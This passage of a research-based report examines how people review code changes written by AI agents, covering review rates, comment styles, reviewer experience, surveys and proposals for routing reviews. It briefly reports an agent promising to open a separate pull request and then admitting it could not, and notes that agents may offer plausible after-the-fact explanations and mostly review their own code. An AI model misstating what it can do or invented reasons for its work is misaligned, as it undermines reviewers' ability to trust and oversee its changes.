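| AI agents only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| People and AI agents | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |

People left a review on only 16% of the agent-written changes. They may have read more than that, because Duma and colleagues had to count a change as unreviewed if a maintainer read it and merged it without writing anything.

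In projects with both human-written and agent-written changes, people reviewed about 30% of each, so they don't seem to avoid a change because an agent wrote it. In the remaining projects, about three quarters of the agent-written changes had no recorded review, so the low overall review rate probably has more to do with how those projects work than with who wrote the code. The clearer difference is that people rarely reviewed an agent's change without an AI reviewer also taking part.

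People wrote 11,118 of the 39,122 review comments on agent-written changes. Duma and colleagues used fixed text rules to class 28.4% of these as steering an AI agent, for example by telling it to fix a failing check, and 7.1% as commands to other automated tools. The remaining 64.5% include criticism of the code as well as "thanks" and "lgtm".

Steering and judging overlap, though. The rules classify a comment as steering if it contains an agent's name and a verb such as "fix" or "update". If Ben told Copilot to fix a date comparison because branches store local time, his comment would count as steering even though it identified the most serious fault in the change.

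Many of these changes also have no independent reviewer. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) studied 6,819 agent-written changes merged in 2025. In about 93% of cases, the developer who gave the agent its task also merged the result. That person knows what the change was for but may never have opened the files. Only 22% of the changes had any review comments.

### How people talk to an agent

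*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) collected 278,790 review conversations about particular lines of code from 300 open-source projects. A person was reviewing an agent's code in only 6,519 of them. The study identified agents by account name, so it counted an agent's change as human if a developer submitted it from their own account.

Conversations were 11.8% longer when a person reviewed an agent's code than when a person reviewed another person's (about 2.0 comments instead of 1.8). Reviewers may have had to work harder, but the count includes the agents' own replies, and agents reply much more reliably than people, who often just fix the code without replying. In one 16-turn conversation, a reviewer asked an agent to move some edits into a separate pull request. The agent said it would, then admitted that it couldn't create pull requests.

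On human-written code, 47.6% of conversations ended with a related edit after the first round of human comments, compared with 17.5% on agent-written code. The share is lower for agents largely because about two thirds of their conversations continued with a reply from the agent. Of the conversations that did end at that point, about half led to an edit, similar to human-written code, so the lower share doesn't show that agents ignore their reviewers.

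The kind of comment changed more than the length of the conversation. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their opening comments were attempts to understand it. On agent-written code, the share was 17%. There are several possible reasons:

- Agents' code may be easier to follow, or come with a fuller description.
- The reviewer may have set the task, and so already know why the change exists.
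- Reviewers may not expect an agent to give a reliable account of its reasons.
- People often phrase a suggestion to a colleague as a question, and may not bother to be polite to an agent.

The last explanation has the most direct support. Comments that made a suggestion without asking a question or criticising the code rose from 11.7% on human-written code to 32.6% on agent-written code. If politeness explains the whole drop in questions, reviewers understand agents' code as well as they understood their colleagues' code. But if they have stopped asking because they don't trust the answers, they may be approving code whose purpose they don't know. The Microsoft classifier treated clarifying questions as not useful, so by its standards the drop would count as an improvement in either case.

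### Comments that point outside the change

In another project, an agent edited a file called `swapParent.ts`, and the reviewer's entire comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function." That function was in a file the agent hadn't touched, and nothing in the change showed that it existed, so the reviewer had to remember it or look for it. Comments like this are therefore one of the few signs of project knowledge that researchers can count.

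Farrag used a program that picks out the names of files, functions and other items in review comments and checks whether each item existed before the change and lies outside the changed files. Of 92,042 human comments on agent-written changes, 6.5% named such an item. When the program looked up the same names in unrelated projects of similar size, 1.1% to 1.4% of comments matched by chance. The program also missed about 40% of the real references in a validation sample, so the true share may be closer to 9%.

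These comments were more common in larger projects. For every tenfold increase in the number of code files, the odds that a comment named outside code were 1.35 times as high. Most of the rise seems to come between small projects (fewer than about 300 code files) and mid-sized ones (about 300 to 3,000). Farrag's evidence is mixed on whether the rise is steeper for agents than for people, as might be expected because an agent sees only part of a large project and should need more pointers to the rest. The main comparison found a slightly steeper rise for agents, but the difference disappeared in a comparison within the same project and month, and other versions of the analysis also disagreed. More than half of the comments were on changes that a developer had submitted from their own account, and that developer may have told the agent what it needed to know.

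Comments that name code outside the change are weak evidence of expertise. A project's owners, members and collaborators should know it best, but they named outside code no more often than other reviewers did. A larger project also has more code to name, and a newcomer can find a helper function by searching for it. The comments show that reviewers sometimes use knowledge from beyond the change, but they don't show that only long-standing reviewers have it.

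### Experience with the project and with agents

Cynthia and colleagues scored developers by the share of a project's pull requests they had written or reviewed. They called roughly the top fifth core developers and the rest peripheral.

| | Core | Peripheral |
|---|---|---|
| Median review comments per agent-written change | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Share of comments about functional problems | 24.9% | 18.3% |
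| Changes the developer edited before merging | 28.3% | 23.5% |
| Changes merged without any automatic checks | 11.2% | 19.1% |

Core developers were more careful on every measure in the table, but the evidence that they noticed different things from peripheral developers is weak. The researchers classified only 340 comments, and the mix of topics did not differ significantly between the groups. In that sample, core developers often proposed a different solution, while peripheral developers often wanted the code reorganised and never mentioned timing or the handling of resources such as memory.

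The scoring is also rough. Cynthia and colleagues seem to have used one cutoff for the whole sample, which averaged little more than one developer per project. Someone who did half the work on a tiny project could therefore rank above a maintainer who did 5% of the work on a huge one. Some checks may be missing because the project had none to run. The score measures experience with the project as a whole, so a core developer may have been new to the files the agent changed.

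As reviewers see more agent-written changes, they might get better at spotting agents' mistakes or become complacent. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written changes between January and July 2025. On average, reviewers approved in 30.5% of their earlier reviews and 36.6% of their later ones. Among the 173 who had done at least 20 reviews, the rate rose from 28% in the first tenth of their reviews to 43% in the last.

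This could reflect complacency, but it could also reflect agents improving during those seven months or developers learning which tasks to give them. Yu and colleagues had no comparison group reviewing human-written changes over the same period, and they didn't check whether the later approvals let more bugs through.

The study found no significant trend in how varied the comments' vocabulary was, how much information the words carried, or how often comments referred to specific code or asked for something. Average length stayed between 16 and 20 words. This is mildly reassuring evidence that comments did not become emptier, but the analysis misses reviewers who start approving changes without comment. Analysis with a language model did show a shift in what individual reviewers wrote about, in a different direction for each person, but they may just have moved to other parts of the project.

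### What reviewers say they need

For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matching questions about human-written and AI-written changes.

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Start with high or very high trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly after reasoning through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
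| Block the change while part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Ask for clarification of difficult logic | 70.9% | 50.0% |
| Stop and ask for more information if ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

These answers imply a problem for generalist reviewers. If reviewers can no longer rely on tests and use their own reasoning instead, they need to know which cases are critical. Carla can reason correctly through every case she thinks of and still approve a fault in the library's reminders, because it doesn't occur to her that branches store dates in local time.

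Zhong and colleagues found a drop in comments aimed at understanding, which also fits the drop in requests for clarification. Of the 158 respondents who explained why AI-written changes are harder to approve, 64 mentioned missing project context, the most common reason. Another 47 mentioned unclear intent or doubts about whether the submitter understood the code. One wrote that "there's no author intent to appeal to".

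People may not act the way they report. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, AI labels had no clear effect on developers' decisions. Survey respondents, however, were probably thinking of everything that comes with an agent's change, including its size and having no one to ask about it.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* appears to draw on the same 239 people, so its agreement with the first survey is not independent confirmation. Of these, 58% reported a moderate or significant increase in the number of pull requests they had to review, and 46% said they were more likely to postpone or skip an AI-written change to unfamiliar code if it came without any context or reason. A change to code that no available reviewer knows may therefore wait a long time or go to whoever is willing to approve it.

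Respondents also considered a hypothetical change that reorganises code without altering its behaviour and has passed its tests. If a human had written it, 52% said they would probably accept it without further explanation, compared with 20% if an AI had written it. The AI question always came second, which may have encouraged people to report a contrast.

Several respondents objected less to AI than to who ends up doing the work. One described a change that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". In the answers about unequal effort, 55 of 128 people mentioned this kind of strain or frustration. These are perceptions, since nobody timed the reviews. Newcomers may be worse off too. The same paper cites an estimate by Afroz and colleagues that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. If projects protect their reviewers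 by turning newcomers away, fewer people get the chance to become experienced reviewers.

### How far the human studies carry over

None of these studies recorded whether a reviewer had edited or reviewed the changed files before, so any estimate of how well a generalist will review an agent's change has to come from research on human-written code.

Unfamiliar files should be almost the same problem for reviewers when an agent writes the change. Carla doesn't know how branches store dates, whoever wrote the latest edit. The effect of large changes probably carries over too. At Microsoft, comments were less useful when a change had more files, and on GitHub, agent-started changes touch more than one file somewhat more often than other changes do. Each extra file is also one more that the reviewer may never have seen.

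When Carla reviews Ana's code, she can ask Ana about it. Ana has probably worked on the file and can say why she compared the dates as she did. An agent can also give an explanation, but it may be plausible and made up afterwards. The developer who set the task knows why the library wants earlier reminders, but perhaps not why line 40 ignores time zones. Because reviewers can learn less from the author of an agent-written change, they may need to know the files even more than studies of human code review suggest.

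A reviewer's mistakes could also do more damage when an agent wrote the code. If Carla suggests a correction that would break something, Ana will probably tell her so, but an agent may make the change anyway. The later edit would then make a harmful comment look useful, so researchers who study agent-written changes can't rely on the change-trigger test as the Microsoft researchers did.

AI help benefits the generalist reviewer, who can ask a model how the system stores due dates and get an answer in seconds. Reviewers in the older studies couldn't do this. Like a quick answer from a colleague, the model's answer saves Carla time but doesn't alert her to a problem she has no reason to suspect. To find such a problem, she has to ask a broader question, such as what the change could break, and then judge the answer.

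Familiarity with a file may also help reviewers less than it used to. Ben's five earlier reviews of the reminder file prepare him well only while the code he read is still there. If agents rewrite the file every month, his record will show long experience with the file, but the code he reviewed will have been replaced.

### An illustrative calculation: three files out of twelve

Suppose an agent changes 12 files. Carla has reviewed three of them before and has never opened the other nine. If she writes one comment on each file, the share of her comments that are useful should be roughly:

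expected share = (3 × rate for known files + 9 × rate for new files) ÷ 12

At Microsoft, the two rates were about 68% and 35%. In the RevHelper data from another company, they were 56% and 51%.

| Files the reviewer knows | With Microsoft's rates | With the other company's rates |
|---|---|---|
| None of 12 | 35% | 51% |
| 3 of 12 | 43% | 52% |
| All 12 | 68% | 56% |

Carla does much worse than someone who knows every file by Microsoft's rates, but the difference is very small by the other company's. The result depends more on the choice of study than on how many files she knows, which is a good reason to treat it as a rough estimate.

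The other assumptions are doubtful too. Carla will probably comment more on the files she knows, and if half of her comments concern those three, her share of useful comments under Microsoft's rates rises from 43% to about 52%. Both sets of rates come from human-written changes reviewed without today's AI tools, and Microsoft's rates class clarifying questions as not useful. Above all, the calculation covers only the comments she writes, so her share would be the same if the agent broke something in one of the nine other files and she didn't notice.

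### Routing, splitting and a first review by AI

Respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* described several habits and proposals for coping, but the paper does not test whether they improve reviews.

Of 171 people who proposed a team rule, 26 wanted to send certain AI-written changes to a suitable person, such as the owner of the login code. In the calculation with Microsoft's rates, giving the nine unfamiliar files to people who know them would raise the expected share of useful comments from 43% to 68%, but it would also add to the queues of people who are probably already busy. Someone still has to read the whole change. A reviewer can find the time-zone fault in the library's system only by comparing the reminder code with the code that stores due dates, so two owners who each read one of those files could both approve the change without noticing the fault.

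Another 24 people wanted to limit the scope of each change, for example by having agents submit large changes in stages. Smaller changes are easier to send to the right person, and splitting one takes an agent little effort if it has permission to open the second pull request. But splitting again risks sending connected edits to different reviewers.

Thirty people proposed controls on volume, such as a limit on how many AI-written changes one contributor can have open. These controls protect reviewers' time but don't give them knowledge they lack. In research the paper cites, Hora and Robbes found that 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects had a policy on AI contributions, and 74% of those policies required human involvement. Requiring the submitter to explain the change would partly make up for the missing author, although the submitter could ask a model to write the explanation.

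Of the 200 respondents who described changes in their own habits, 18 had started using AI to help with reviews, in some cases before a person looked at the code. This could leave people more time for design and risk. But Zhong and colleagues found that projects adopted only 16.6% of code suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those from people. Of the 383 unadopted AI suggestions they examined, 29% were wrong. AI reviewers also rarely passed on project-specific knowledge, such as the new name of a class. Human suggestions of that kind had the highest adoption rate, at 76%.

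These figures end in November 2025, and current models are considerably stronger, but even a stronger model isn't independent when it reviews its own code. In 94% of the 928 conversations where an agent reviewed agent-written code, the code was its own. An agent that overlooked local time when it wrote the reminder code could easily overlook it again in review. For a generalist like Carla, a more helpful first pass might list every place in the system that reads or writes a due date, so that she knows where to look before she decides.
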